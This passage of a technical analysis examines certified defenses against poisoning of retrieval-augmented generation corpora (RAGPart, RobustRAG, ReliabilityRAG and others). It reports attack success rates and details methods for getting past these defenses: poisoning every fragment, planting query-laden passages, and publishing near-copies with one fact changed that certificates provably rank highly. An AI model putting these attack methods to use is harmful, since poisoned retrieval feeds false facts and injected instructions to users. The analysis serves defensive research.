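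Replacing the average with a median might also help. RAGPart takes its groups of $k$ from Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), who warn in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* that an attacker can shift an average of GPS positions by sending extreme coordinates. They combine numerical outputs by taking the median of each coordinate. If one of three vectors in a group is poisoned, each coordinate of the median lies between the two clean values, however extreme the poisoned value is. But the resulting bound on the score could still be loose over hundreds of coordinates.

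The simplest way to avoid the assumption is to set $k=1$, so that each search uses one fragment per document without averaging. Two poisoned fragments out of five then spoil two of the five searches, which is less than half. But single fragments represent documents less well. On average, RAGPart found a correct document for 43% of queries on Natural Questions with $k=1$ and for 49% with $k=3$.

### From one label to a list of documents

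The vote comes from classification, where it does provide a certificate. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against an attacker who adds or removes training examples. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote on the label. Each example belongs to only one part, so adding or removing it can change only one vote. If the winning label has 30 votes and the runner-up has 13, the winner still leads 22 to 21 after eight votes switch to the runner-up. The label is therefore certified against eight additions or removals, whatever the examples contain. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images.

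Sun and colleagues apply the vote to overlapping groups of messages. An agent receives messages from several others, some of them false, and makes a separate decision from each group of $k$ messages. If the winning decision has more votes than there are groups containing a false message, at least one group without false messages must have produced it. This test uses the actual votes, so it doesn't require the groups without false messages to agree beforehand.

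These guarantees concern a single winner. A retriever that returns ten documents also returns the one with the tenth most appearances, which may be in only a few lists, so a poisoned document can enter the result without coming close to a majority. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their vote loses the original guarantee for this reason, and that returning only one document would restore it but could make the retriever much less useful. The single winner would still have to pass the test. In the plain version with two poisoned fragments, nine of the ten groups contain poison, so the winner would need all ten votes.

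The intersection rule in effect applies this strict test to every document it returns. A document in all ten lists must also be in the list that uses only its three clean fragments, so poison in the other two can't be the reason it was found. This is true however extreme the poisoned vectors are. The argument fails if the poison reaches a third fragment. It also fails if no document appears in all ten lists, because the method then picks documents at random from everything the searches found.

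Several poisoned documents make the vote harder to protect. A clean document drops out of a list only if a poisoned one enters it. With $n_a$ poisoned documents, each with $x$ spoiled groups, a clean document therefore keeps at least $\binom{N}{k}-n_a x$ appearances, while no poisoned document has more than $x$. The condition becomes

$$x < \frac{1}{n_a+1}\binom{N}{k},$$

again assuming that the clean searches agree. With five fragments, groups of three and poison in two fragments of each document, $x$ is 3. The limit is 3.3 for two poisoned documents and 2.5 for three, so the condition covers only two. With 15 fragments it would cover 33, but finer cutting is costly. With the multilingual E5 retriever on the financial texts and groups of three, RAGPart found a correct document for 60% of queries with five fragments and for 33% with 15.

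### Poison in every fragment

An attacker who writes the whole document can put poison in all of its fragments. Then $n_p=N$, and for groups of two or more there is no group without poison and none with only one poisoned fragment. Every group is spoiled, so the condition becomes

$$\binom{N}{k} < \frac12\binom{N}{k},$$

which is false for every $N$ and every $k\ge 2$. For $k=1$, RAGPart's formula counts all $N$ groups as harmless, because a group of one fragment can't contain two poisoned ones. But nothing dilutes the poison when there is no averaging, so the plain count is the right one. All $N$ searches are spoiled, and the condition fails here too.

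Both the proof and the defense fail in this case. If every fragment of a document scores above the cut-off of every search, so does every average of those fragments. The document then appears in all the lists, and even the intersection rule returns it. An attacker could achieve this by answering the target query in each paragraph. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* tested this kind of writing on ordinary document splitting. With 128-character chunks, a document's best chunk kept a median of 81% of the whole document's similarity to the query when the attack made each chunk self-contained, compared with 30% to 34% for three older attacks.

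### Attack success and the loss of correct documents

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart on Natural Questions, which has 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and FiQA, which has about 58,000 financial texts. They chose 512 queries and three random irrelevant documents for each, then used four attacks to try to make these documents retrievable. The first is HotFlip, the gradient-guided token search that Zhong and colleagues used, and the second is a variant that spreads the tokens throughout the document. The third, "query as poison", inserts the query itself. The fourth, AdvRAGgen, which they introduce, fine-tunes a language model to paraphrase the document so that it is close to the query without copying it.

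An attack counts as successful if the retriever returns at least one poisoned document. The table gives the average over Contriever, ANCE, multilingual E5 and GTE Large, with each document split into five fragments and the fragments taken in groups of three.

| Attack success (%) | Natural Questions, no defense | Natural Questions, RAGPart | FiQA, no defense | FiQA, RAGPart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
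| HotFlip | 44.0 | 0.3 | 53.5 | 0.3 |
| HotFlip, spread out | 40.3 | 3.3 | 53.3 | 2.3 |
| Query as poison | 70.5 | 1.3 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| AdvRAGgen | 80.3 | 5.3 | 89.5 | 8.8 |

These reductions are large, and averaging the vectors contributes to them. On FiQA, the plain version with the same vote still let about 40% of attacks through. A filter for unnatural text would do little against the last two attacks, because their documents were more predictable to GPT-2 than clean ones.

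HotFlip was weak against the two newer retrievers, E5 and GTE Large, partly because Pathmanathan and colleagues limited it to 30 iterations. In a smaller test on E5 with 100 iterations, its success rate rose from 16% to 90% without a defense but stayed at 2% or less with RAGPart. However, all four attacks target the vector of the whole document rather than the averaged vectors that RAGPart searches, so the results provide little evidence of how well RAGPart would withstand an attacker who knows the defense.

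RAGPart also fails to retrieve many correct documents. The next table shows the share of queries for which the retriever returned at least one correct document when there was no attack.

| Correct document found (%) | Natural Questions, no defense | Natural Questions, RAGPart | FiQA, no defense | FiQA, RAGPart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78 | 54 | 58 | 36 |
| ANCE | 55 | 18 | 33 | 17 |
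| Multilingual E5 | 94 | 76 | 79 | 60 |
| GTE Large | 69 | 49 | 64 | 43 |

On both collections, RAGPart fails on about a third of the queries that the undefended retrievers answered successfully, a loss that Pathmanathan and colleagues call minimal. On FiQA, the plain version found a correct document for 51% of queries, compared with 59% without a defense and 39% with RAGPart.

It is also unclear how much the vote contributes. In a test of AdvRAGgen against E5 on FiQA, 14% of attacks succeeded with groups of three out of five fragments. Only 7% succeeded with all five fragments averaged into one vector, and this setting found correct documents equally often. Having one vector per document means there is only one search and no vote, and the counting condition fails for two poisoned fragments. In this test, the condition was a poor guide to which setting resists attacks best.

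### RAGMask

The companion method, RAGMask, looks for the poison after an ordinary search. It retrieves more documents than it needs, hides a few tokens of each at a time and measures the similarity to the query again. If hiding some tokens lowers the similarity by at least a threshold $\delta$, RAGMask removes them. It then ranks the cleaned documents again and returns the best $p$. Attack success averaged 5% on Natural Questions and 3% on FiQA. RAGMask found correct documents for 61% and 44% of queries, more often than RAGPart did. RAGMask has no robustness guarantee. An attacker could repeat the poison, so that hiding one copy hardly changes the similarity. RAGMask can also remove the words that make an honest document relevant, because hiding them lowers the similarity too. The results depend heavily on $\delta$. Against AdvRAGgen on FiQA, with ten tokens hidden at a time, raising $\delta$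 from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the share of queries with a correct document from 66% to 74%, but attack success rose from 7% to 49%.

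## Whole injected passages and small-change certificates

An attacker who writes a whole document can defeat RAGPart by putting poisoned text in every fragment. CertDR and RobustMask certify rankers against small edits, so their guarantees don't cover new documents, and tighter bounds would not change that.

### A new passage is not an edit

A top-K certificate covers only permitted edits of documents already in the candidate list. A passage that the attacker writes from scratch is not such an edit, so the certificate does not limit its score. Suppose the tenth document scores 0.62, and a certificate proves that no permitted edit can raise any lower-ranked document above 0.55. A new passage that scores 0.90 still enters the top ten without violating the certificate.

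Treating the new passage as an existing document in which every word has changed does not give a useful guarantee in RobustMask, by Liu and colleagues. There, a score can rise by at most $\Delta$, the share of masked copies that show an altered word. If every word differs, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Even if only half the words differ, $\Delta$ is 0.99 for a 58-word passage with six words visible in each copy.

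In CertDR, by Wu and colleagues, a single word from outside the synonym list can make the bound vacuous. Both methods compare the two texts word by word, so neither budget covers a passage of a different length.

Injecting a passage doesn't invalidate the certificate for the original documents. Adding a document can't lower the $K$-th highest score in a list, so edited versions of those ranked below the top $K$ still can't enter it. This assumes that the first search still finds the original top $K$, which may not happen if the attacker adds enough passages to crowd those documents out of the candidate list.

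If the operator computes a new certificate after the attack, however, it may help the attacker. Suppose the injected passage takes third place and pushes the legitimate document in tenth place down to eleventh. A new top-10 certificate would prove that no small edit can return that document to the top 10.

### An exact copy of the top passage

A more ambitious certificate would cover every possible text instead of only edits. For a ranker $f$, it would have to show that

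$$f(q,t) < f(q,d_K) \quad \text{for every text } t.$$

This is impossible for any ranker that scores a document using only the query and the document's text. The attacker can choose $t$ to be an exact copy of the top document $d_1$. The copy then gets the same score as the original, $f(q,d_1)$, which is at least as high as $f(q,d_K)$, so it takes a place in the top ten and pushes the tenth document out.

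Smoothing doesn't help, because the two texts have the same random copies and so the same average score. A dense retriever gives both the same vector. In RAGPart, both have the same fragments and appear in the same lists. A larger or better-trained model has the same limitation if the text is its only input.

Operators can remove exact copies with a duplicate filter, and such copies arguably do little harm anyway because they contain the same information. The argument above doesn't apply to a duplicate filter, because the filter compares documents with each other instead of scoring each one separately. But if the attacker changes a few words, the filter has to choose between two similar texts.

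Suppose one page lists a clinic's closing time as 5 p.m. and a near-copy lists it as 8 p.m. The attacker may have written either one. A filter that uses only the texts keeps the same page whichever one the attacker wrote, so in one of the two cases it keeps the attacker's page. General knowledge helps when the right answer is widely known, but people often search for details that no model has learned.

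### A copy with one fact changed

Certificates for small edits make a false copy more dangerous, because the bounds that limit how far a score can rise also limit how far it can fall. Ye and colleagues prove both directions for classifiers. For rankers, the downward bound follows from the upward one, which holds for any ranker $f$ with scores between 0 and 1 and therefore also holds for the reversed ranker $1-f$. If an edit can raise the reversed score by at most 0.10, it can lower the original score by at most 0.10.

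Let $c$ be a copy of the top document $d_1$ with $R$ words changed, and let $g$ be the score under random masking. Then

$$g(q,c) \ge g(q,d_1) - \Delta.$$

If the right-hand side is above the score at position $K$, the copy is certain to enter the top $K$.

For example, a 58-word passage stating that the capital of France is Paris ranks first with a score of 0.95. An attacker publishes a copy that replaces "Paris" with "Berlin". With six words visible at a time, changing one word shifts the score by at most 0.10, so the copy scores at least 0.85. If the tenth document scores 0.60, the false copy provably enters the top ten. If "Paris" occurs three times and the attacker replaces every occurrence, $\Delta$ is 0.28 and the copy still scores at least 0.67. With four replacements, the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.59, just below the tenth document's score, although the copy's actual score may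 be much higher.

The attacker only needs to run the search, copy the first result and change the fact, without access to the model or its scores. If the attacker publishes nine such copies and every honest document except the original scores below 0.85, the original and the copies fill the top ten.

The false copy's guarantee also applies more often than the operator's. To certify a query, the operator needs a score gap larger than $\Delta$ between positions $K$ and $K+1$, while the attacker needs a gap that large between positions 1 and $K$, which is the sum of $K-1$ neighboring gaps. Suppose scores fall evenly from 0.95 in first place to 0.60 in tenth and continue at the same rate. Neighboring scores then differ by about 0.04, which is too little for the operator to certify the query against even one altered word. But the gap from first to tenth is 0.35, so a copy with one changed word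 is certain to enter the top ten.

CertDR is less exposed to this problem because its bound covers only synonym swaps. "Berlin" is not a synonym of "Paris", so the bound doesn't guarantee the false copy a high score. RobustMask allows any replacement word, which is its main advantage over CertDR but a drawback here. Liu and colleagues' budget includes every text with at most $R$ changed words, even those that reverse the meaning, though they write that all texts within the budget should ideally mean the same to a human reader. A ranker that is stable under all of these changes can't react strongly to any single word, even an important one.

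Researchers found the same conflict earlier in image classification. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied small changes that alter what an image shows but not the label a classifier gives it. Classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to this attack than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) confirmed this using human labelers, and found that training against larger changes increased the vulnerability. The attack also broke some certified defenses. When a small change alters an image's true label, proving that the classifier's label stays the same proves that the classifier will be wrong.

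Dense retrievers have a similar weakness even without smoothing. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) compares how retrievers score documents and edited versions that reverse their meaning. When the edit changed less than 2% of the characters, BM25 scored the original higher in about 84% of pairs. Two dense retrievers were close to chance at every edit size (54–61% for Qwen3 and 49–56% for Jina), and their typical score gap was near zero. BM25 doesn't understand negation either, so its preference for the original may come from side effects of the edits, such as slightly longer text. Dense retrievers often score the reversed document about as high as the original without smoothing, and smoothing's lower bound makes that outcome certain.

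### "The capital of France is Berlin"

Pathmanathan and colleagues give this sentence as an example of a poison that neither RAGPart nor RAGMask can stop. Another of their examples is a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. True and false sentences about Everest's location have the same topic, and retrievers learn to measure similarity of meaning, not truth. Both defenses target text that makes an irrelevant document retrievable. The false sentence is already relevant to the question, so there is no such text to remove or dilute.

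Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no defense at the retrieval stage can stop such documents, and that the defense has to come when the language model writes its answer. This is largely right for defenses that use only the text, for the same reason that a filter can't choose between the two closing times. But it is too broad for retrieval in general, because a search system can also use information about who published a page and when.

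They do suggest training the retriever with more "hard negatives", documents that look relevant but are not, as a possible improvement. This might teach a retriever where Everest is, but not when a particular clinic closes. It also conflicts with certification against arbitrary word changes. To rank the false sentence far below the true one, a retriever has to react strongly to a single word, which the certificate rules out.

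### How often injected passages are retrieved

In April 2026, Li and colleagues published a test of injection attacks on eight dense retrievers, six of them built on large language models. The attacker, who had full access to each model's weights, sorted a set of training queries into 10 or 50 groups by similarity and used HotFlip, the gradient-guided token search, to write one 50-token document for each group. Li and colleagues then added these documents to the collection and ran test queries that the attacker had not seen. The table shows the share of test queries for which at least one planted document appeared in the top 20 results, with 10 and then 50 planted documents.

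| Success in top 20 (%), 10 / 50 documents | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8 / 94.8 | 49.0 / 89.3 | 94.4 / 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3 / 21.2 | 0.6 / 6.1 | 22.7 / 55.0 |
| Linq | 4.5 / 14.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 15.6 / 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4 / 11.9 | 5.4 / 10.1 | 8.7 / 24.1 |
| DIVER | 10.6 / 20.7 | 5.6 / 8.4 | 3.7 / 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 1.3 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 11.0 |
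| ReasonIR | 0.8 / 3.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Fifty planted documents, less than 0.001% of the MS MARCO passages, reached the top 20 for 89.3% of queries with Contriever. Retrievers built on large language models resisted the attack much better, though it still succeeded on 43.8% of HotpotQA queries with Linq. GTE never returned a planted document. Li and colleagues could not establish why, partly because its developers haven't published its training details. Documents written against one retriever had a success rate below 1% on every other retriever tested.

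Li and colleagues describe full access to the model as the worst case, which is true of this type of attack but not of injection in general. In this type of attack, the planted documents are strings of unrelated word fragments, often in several scripts, and they have to match queries the attacker has never seen. An attacker who targets one particular question can put that question on a page without any access to the model.

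*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* tests this simpler attack on 300 queries from SciFact, a benchmark for checking scientific claims, and 323 from NFCorpus, a medical one. For each query, the attacker added five passages that contained the query. The dense retriever BGE-small returned at least one of them in the top ten for 100% of queries on both benchmarks. When the passages also contained instructions aimed at a language model, it did so for 100% of queries on SciFact and 98.8% on NFCorpus. With the query-only passages, nDCG@10 fell from 0.713 to 0.269 on SciFact and from 0.345 to 0.137 on NFCorpus.

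A single passage was often enough to reach the top ten. In a search that combined BM25 with an older vector method, one passage did so for 100% of SciFact queries and 88.9% of NFCorpus queries. The attacker didn't need the exact wording of the query. On 162 longer SciFact queries, five passages with only four randomly chosen query terms reached the top ten 89.5% of the time, and with two terms they did so 39.5% of the time.

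These collections are small, with 5,183 and 3,633 documents, so the planted passages had less competition than they would on the web. BGE-small is also a small model, and retrieving a passage doesn't mean a language model will base its answer on it. But Pathmanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 2.7 million passages of Natural Questions, where they added text to irrelevant documents. Without a defense, GTE Large (not the GTE in the table) retrieved a poisoned document for 10% of queries under HotFlip and for 63% when the added text was the query itself. Resistance to gradient-based attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to injection.

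The stress test also includes a filter that rejects passages containing too many of the query's terms. Against planted passages with four query terms, one setting cut the attack's success in the combined search to 5.3% on SciFact and 0.3% on NFCorpus. But it also reduced nDCG@10 when there was no attack, from 0.465 to 0.082 on SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.065 on NFCorpus. The filter removed most of the useful results because relevant documents tend to contain the query's terms too. A second method, which favors results that differ from those already chosen, didn't lower the attack's success at all. It picks the highest-scoring passage first, which may be a planted one.

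### Where small-edit certificates still apply

Attackers can't always add a page, and an existing page is sometimes more useful to them than a new one. Contributors to a company's internal wiki may be allowed to edit pages but not create them. On the open web, an established page may have links and a reputation that a new page lacks. Wu and colleagues designed CertDR with search-engine spam in mind, where site owners keep adjusting their pages to raise their rankings. Synonym swaps suit this purpose because the text still reads naturally and gets past spam filters. Pathmanathan and colleagues mention sellers' product pages and also legal search, where someone may want the system to return a document with an incorrect judgment.

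In these cases, a sound certificate makes manipulation harder to hide. An attacker who can't reach the top ten by changing three words has to change more, and readers, other editors and spam filters are more likely to notice a larger edit. A wiki could rely on the certificate to publish edits of up to three words immediately, and hold larger edits and new pages for review. It would have to count changes from the last reviewed version, since an attacker could otherwise rewrite a page three words at a time. It would also have to send insertions and deletions to reviewers, because masking certificates cover only replacements.

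Even this arrangement wouldn't protect the facts on pages that already rank highly. An attacker could change "Paris" to "Berlin" in the top result, and by the calculation above, the page would stay in the top ten.

### Information beyond the text

A guarantee against new passages needs information that the attacker can't fake by writing a different text. One candidate is provenance, a reliable record of who published a passage and when. If an operator indexes only pages from approved publishers, outsiders can't inject passages unless the approval process or a publisher's security fails. Publication dates could help distinguish an original from a false copy, because the original is older. But a rule that always prefers the older version would also hide corrections and updates, such as new opening hours.

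A system can also limit the number of passages it returns from each source. If the top $K$ may include at most $m$ passages per source and the attacker controls at most $a$ sources, the attacker can hold at most $a \times m$ of the $K$ places, whatever the passages contain. For example, if each source is limited to one passage and the attacker controls three sources, at least seven of ten results come from someone else, provided that the search finds enough other sources. The guarantee follows from counting alone, so it holds for any ranker and requires no smoothing.

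The value of $a$ is hard to justify because domain names and user accounts are cheap, so an attacker can pose as many sources unless the operator ties each one to something hard to obtain in bulk, such as a verified identity. The limit can also remove good results, for instance when the five best passages all come from Wikipedia. And it still lets some of the attacker's passages through, so a further guarantee is needed that a few false passages can't change the final answer. RobustRAG tries to provide this for the language model's output, assuming that at most a fixed number of the retrieved passages are malicious.

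## Guarantees that count injected passages

A certificate against whole injected passages can't restrict their wording, so its perturbation budget limits how many there are. The budget is the number of malicious passages allowed among those a search returns, such as one in the top ten. This differs from the number the attacker publishes, because fifty planted passages may fill the top ten for one query and miss it entirely for the next.

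### What new passages can displace

If a system scores each passage using only the query and that passage's own text, adding new passages doesn't change the original passages' scores or their order relative to each other. If $e$ new passages outrank them, each original moves down $e$ places, so the first $k-e$ of the original top $k$ stay in the top $k$ and only the last $e$ drop out. For example, with three injected passages in the top ten, the original first seven results remain there.

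This holds for any cross-encoder or dense retriever, without smoothing or special training. No ranker that uses only the text can guarantee more, because it can't keep out copies of the first result.

The argument fails when passages affect each other's scores. BM25, for example, gives a word slightly less weight in every passage when new passages containing it are added. A ranker that processes several candidates together could reorder its whole list because of one new passage.

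With reranking, each injected passage can still remove at most one original result from the top ten, but that result can be any of the ten, not only the lowest. Suppose the first search passes on 100 candidates, and the ranker moves the last of them to first place. An injected passage that enters the candidate list pushes out the 100th candidate, so the top result disappears.

### From displaced neighbors to votes

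A nearest-neighbor classifier finds the $k$ labeled examples closest to an input and returns their most common label. An injected example can take one vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up, so the label is safe from $e$ injected examples if the winner leads by more than $2e$ votes. If eight of eleven neighbors vote "spam" and three vote "not spam", two injected examples can at worst change the vote to 6–5, and a third could reverse it. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) bases its certificate on this vote.

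Accounting for which neighbors are displaced can improve the result. Injected examples push out the most distant neighbors first. If those are the three "not spam" votes, the first three injected examples only replace votes that already favored the attacker, so the label is safe against five injected examples instead of two.

Recommender systems are harder to protect, because they learn from everyone's ratings and a fake user can change the score of every item. *PORE* (2023) limits this influence by training many recommenders, each on a random sample of users, and recommending the items that most of them choose. With 1,000 genuine users, one fake user and samples of 100, only about 10% of the samples contain the fake user. Each recommender also chooses a limited number of items, so the attacker can't raise every rival item at once. *PORE* proves that at least $r$ of the $N$ items it would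 recommend without an attack stay on the list. The number $r$, called the certified intersection size, falls as the number of fake users grows.

In a list of ten search results, a certified intersection size of seven would mean that seven of the original results remain. When the system scores passages separately, this follows from displacement alone, with $r=k-e$. The guarantee doesn't cover positions, so three injected passages could still take the top three places. *PORE*'s sampling would be more useful for a search engine that learns from clicks, where fake users could influence all the scores.

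### RobustRAG: an answer that survives a few bad passages

A language model that reads ten retrieved passages together can follow a single malicious one, even if the other nine are correct. RobustRAG, the defense in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), therefore has the model answer separately from each passage, or from each small group of passages, and then combines the answers. An injected passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group.

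A plain vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers, so one version of RobustRAG counts keywords. It discards answers of "I don't know", extracts the keywords from the rest, and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least

$$t=\min(\alpha n,\ \beta)$$

answers, where $n$ is the number of answers left. For short questions, Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=3$. The language model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords, in alphabetical order, without seeing the passages.

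Suppose ten passages about the world's highest mountain are each in their own group, and one injected passage pushes out the tenth. Of the nine remaining originals, six yield "Everest", one yields "K2" and two yield no answer. If the attacker's passage also yields an answer, $n$ is 8 and $t$ is 1.6. "Everest" has six mentions and always survives. "Fuji", which only the attacker's passage supports, has one mention and never survives. "K2" already has one mention from an original passage, so the attacker can make it survive by adding a second.

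The final prompt can therefore contain only two sets of names, Everest alone or Everest and K2. The certification procedure runs the language model with each set. If both answers contain "Everest", no injected passage can make the system miss the correct answer. When the attacker can affect whether more keywords are included, the procedure tries every combination, but it stops without certifying the answer if there are more than about 15 of these keywords.

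This works only if $t$ exceeds the number of injected passages. If only four originals had yielded an answer, $t$ would be 1, and a single mention would be enough to keep "Fuji" or any other word the attacker chose. The printed certification procedure doesn't check for this case and tries only keywords from the original answers. The experiments probably included such a check, because the reported results include no certified answers with five of ten passages injected, a setting in which the printed procedure could still certify some. With the settings above, certifying an answer against one injected passage requires answers from at least five of the nine originals, and certifying against two is impossible because $t$ can't exceed 2.

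### Combining next-token probabilities

Keywords lose too much information for long answers, so a second version of RobustRAG combines next-token probabilities instead. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. Since a probability is at most 1, $e$ injected passages can add at most $e$ to any token's total.

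If the nine original passages give "Everest" a total of 6.2 and the runner-up 1.1, the lead is 5.1. One injected passage can reduce it to 4.1 at most, so the model is certain to write "Everest". For long texts, RobustRAG chooses the leading token only if its lead exceeds a threshold $\eta$, and otherwise uses the token that the model would write without any passages. If the original passages produce a lead $g$, there are four cases:

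- If $g>\eta+e$, RobustRAG always writes the leading token.
- If $|\eta-e|<g\le\eta+e$, the attacker can choose between the leading token and the no-passage token.
- If $0<g\le\eta-e$, RobustRAG always writes the no-passage token.
- Otherwise, the attacker may be able to introduce a token of their own, and certification fails.

Whenever the attacker can choose between two continuations, the procedure follows both, so the possible answers form a tree. The worst complete answer in the tree is the certified result. On short biographies, with $\eta=4$ and Mistral-7B as the language model, RobustRAG had a certified quality score of 51.2 out of 100, as rated by another language model. Without an attack, RobustRAG scored 63.4 and ordinary RAG scored 78.4.

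Xiang and colleagues mark some of the other biography scores as approximate. When the tree had more than about 1,000 possible answers, they sometimes rated a random sample of 100 and reported the lowest score. The sample may miss the worst answer, so the true minimum could be lower, and these scores aren't true certificates.

### Certified accuracy on RealtimeQA

The main experiments use 100 questions per dataset and ten passages from Google Search per question. RealtimeQA's questions are about the news, and language models can rarely answer them from memory. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. "One injected" means the attacker adds a passage, which pushes out the tenth. "One replaced" means the attacker can remove any one of the ten passages and add another.

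| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Certified, one injected | Certified, one replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81 | 71 | 59 |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 71 | 38 | 28 |
| RealtimeQA, probabilities | 62 | 37 | 23 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 61 | 26 | 20 |
| Natural Questions, probabilities | 62 | 29 | 13 |

On RealtimeQA with short written answers, the keyword version was correct on 71% of questions without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It was certified correct on 38%. For a system that reranks a fixed candidate list, the certified figure is 28%, because an injected passage may then remove any of the original results.

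Certified accuracy falls as the number of injected passages grows. For multiple-choice questions, where RobustRAG uses a simple vote, certified accuracy falls from 71% with one injected passage to just over 50% with three. For short written answers, it reaches zero when the attacker controls five of the ten passages.

Many questions fail the certificate because few passages contain the answer. On the same 100 RealtimeQA questions, Shen, Imana and colleagues (*ReliabilityRAG*, 2025) found that only 26% of the retrieved documents, on average, contained the correct answer word for word. When only two or three passages support an answer, the certificate can cover few injected passages.

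RobustRAG certifies the generated answer but not the ranking of the passages. Its guarantee assumes that the attacker has already placed malicious passages in the retrieved list, at any position, including first. It does not bound how many the attacker can get into the list. It also counts an answer as correct if the correct text appears anywhere in it, so "Everest or Fuji" would pass if the correct answer were "Everest".

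RobustRAG's certification procedure needs the original passages and the correct answer. An operator can therefore measure what share of benchmark questions have a guarantee, but can't tell whether a user's new question has one.

### Cost and questions with few good passages

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that such defenses require extra computation and several passages that each contain enough information to answer the question. Xiang and colleagues measured a moderate slowdown, with response times 1.16 to 3.65 times those of ordinary RAG. Ten separate runs take less than ten times as long as one ordinary run because each reads only one passage. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured a larger slowdown, about five to seven times, for the keyword version.

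The defense's need for several good passages is a harder objection to answer. Xiang and colleagues argue that any defense that relies only on the passages has this limitation, because even a person can't identify the truth once malicious passages outnumber useful ones. This is a fair reply when a question has one good passage and one false copy, since a vote can't decide between them, but it doesn't cover questions that require facts from two different passages. Larger groups help a little. Groups of three removed the probability version's seven-point accuracy loss on RealtimeQA but lowered its certified accuracy.

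In Quan and colleagues' tests without an attack, the keyword version reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy from 73% to 57% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, but raised it from 82% to 87% on MS MARCO. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting complex questions into simpler ones and answering each separately, but leave this to future work.

### Bounding a vector instead of an answer

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated runs by combining the passages before the language model reads them. It retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 groups of three. It joins each group's passage vectors into one long vector, then looks for the group whose vector has more than half of all the group vectors within the smallest radius. The language model receives a weighted average of that group's passage vectors.

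The guarantee requires the groups without poison to be in the majority. For $K$ passages, groups of $n$ and $e$ poisoned passages, the condition is

$$\binom{K-e}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}.$$

The count is the same as for RAGPart's plain version, with whole passages in place of fragments. The guarantee covers one poisoned passage, which leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but not two, which leave only 20.

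Suppose that, however the attacker changes $e$ passages, more than half of the group vectors stay within a distance $R$ of the chosen group's vector. By the theorem, the attack can then move the chosen vector by at most $2R$. After the attack, the new choice also has more than half of the vectors within $R$ of it. The two majorities must share at least one vector, which is within $R$ of both choices, so the choices are at most $2R$ apart. Finding the best center exactly takes too long, so PRA-RAG chooses one of the group vectors, and the bound becomes $3R$.

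This follows from the count alone, with no assumption about what the poison looks like. The bound also works in both directions, so in principle an operator could compute it from a list that may already contain poison, whereas RobustRAG's certificate requires the clean passages.

But a bound on the vector is much weaker than a bound on the answer. Since one changed passage affects 21 groups, $R$ has to cover 50 of the 56 vectors to ensure that 29 remain. The average bounds that Tan and colleagues report under attack range from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or 48 to 134 degrees. With the Vicuna-7B language model, they are all above 99 degrees, so they don't rule out a vector at right angles to the original, which would have no similarity to it by this measure. The smaller bounds don't guarantee the answer either, because changing "Everest" to "Fuji" may move a passage's vector very little. Also, the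 theorem covers the long joined vectors, but the language model receives their weighted average.

### Keeping the passages that agree

ReliabilityRAG, by Shen and colleagues, shares three authors with RobustRAG and is meant to fix that method's loss of information. It also has the language model answer from each document separately, but it uses these answers only to choose documents. A second network checks each pair of answers for contradictions. ReliabilityRAG then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents, and has the language model read the chosen documents together.

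If the contradiction detector makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the chosen set consists of exactly the benign documents. For example, with seven benign documents and three malicious ones, the benign documents agree with each other and form a set of seven. Any set that includes a malicious document must exclude all seven, so it has at most three members. This argument depends on the theorem's assumption that every malicious answer contradicts every benign one.

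A second theorem allows for errors. Let $m$ be the number of benign documents, $\epsilon_1$ the probability that the detector wrongly reports a contradiction between two of them, and $\epsilon_2$ the probability that it misses one between a benign and a malicious document. The theorem requires at most a fifth of the $k$ documents to be malicious, and

$$\epsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m},\qquad \epsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{2.72\,(1+\delta)\,m},$$

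where $\mu$ is a constant below one half and $\delta$ one between 0 and 1. If the errors are independent and $k$ is large enough, the probability of choosing a malicious document falls exponentially with $k$.

This guarantee is close to vacuous for an ordinary list of ten results. With two malicious documents and $\mu=\tfrac14$, the first condition requires the detector to raise false alarms on fewer than 3.1% of benign pairs. Even when this holds, the proof's upper bound on the probability of one of its two failure events alone is about 75%. Longer lists lower this bound, but they also require a lower false-alarm rate, because $\mu/m$ shrinks as $m$ grows. A detector with 5% false alarms violates the condition once there are ten benign documents.

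Simulations are more encouraging. With a 5% false alarm rate and 20% or 40% of contradictions missed, the chosen set almost never included a malicious document until about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty, were malicious. But the simulations also treat the detector's errors as independent. If eight documents all yield "Mount Everest", the detector makes the same comparison eight times, so an attacker who finds an answer that it accepts once can probably get that answer accepted every time.

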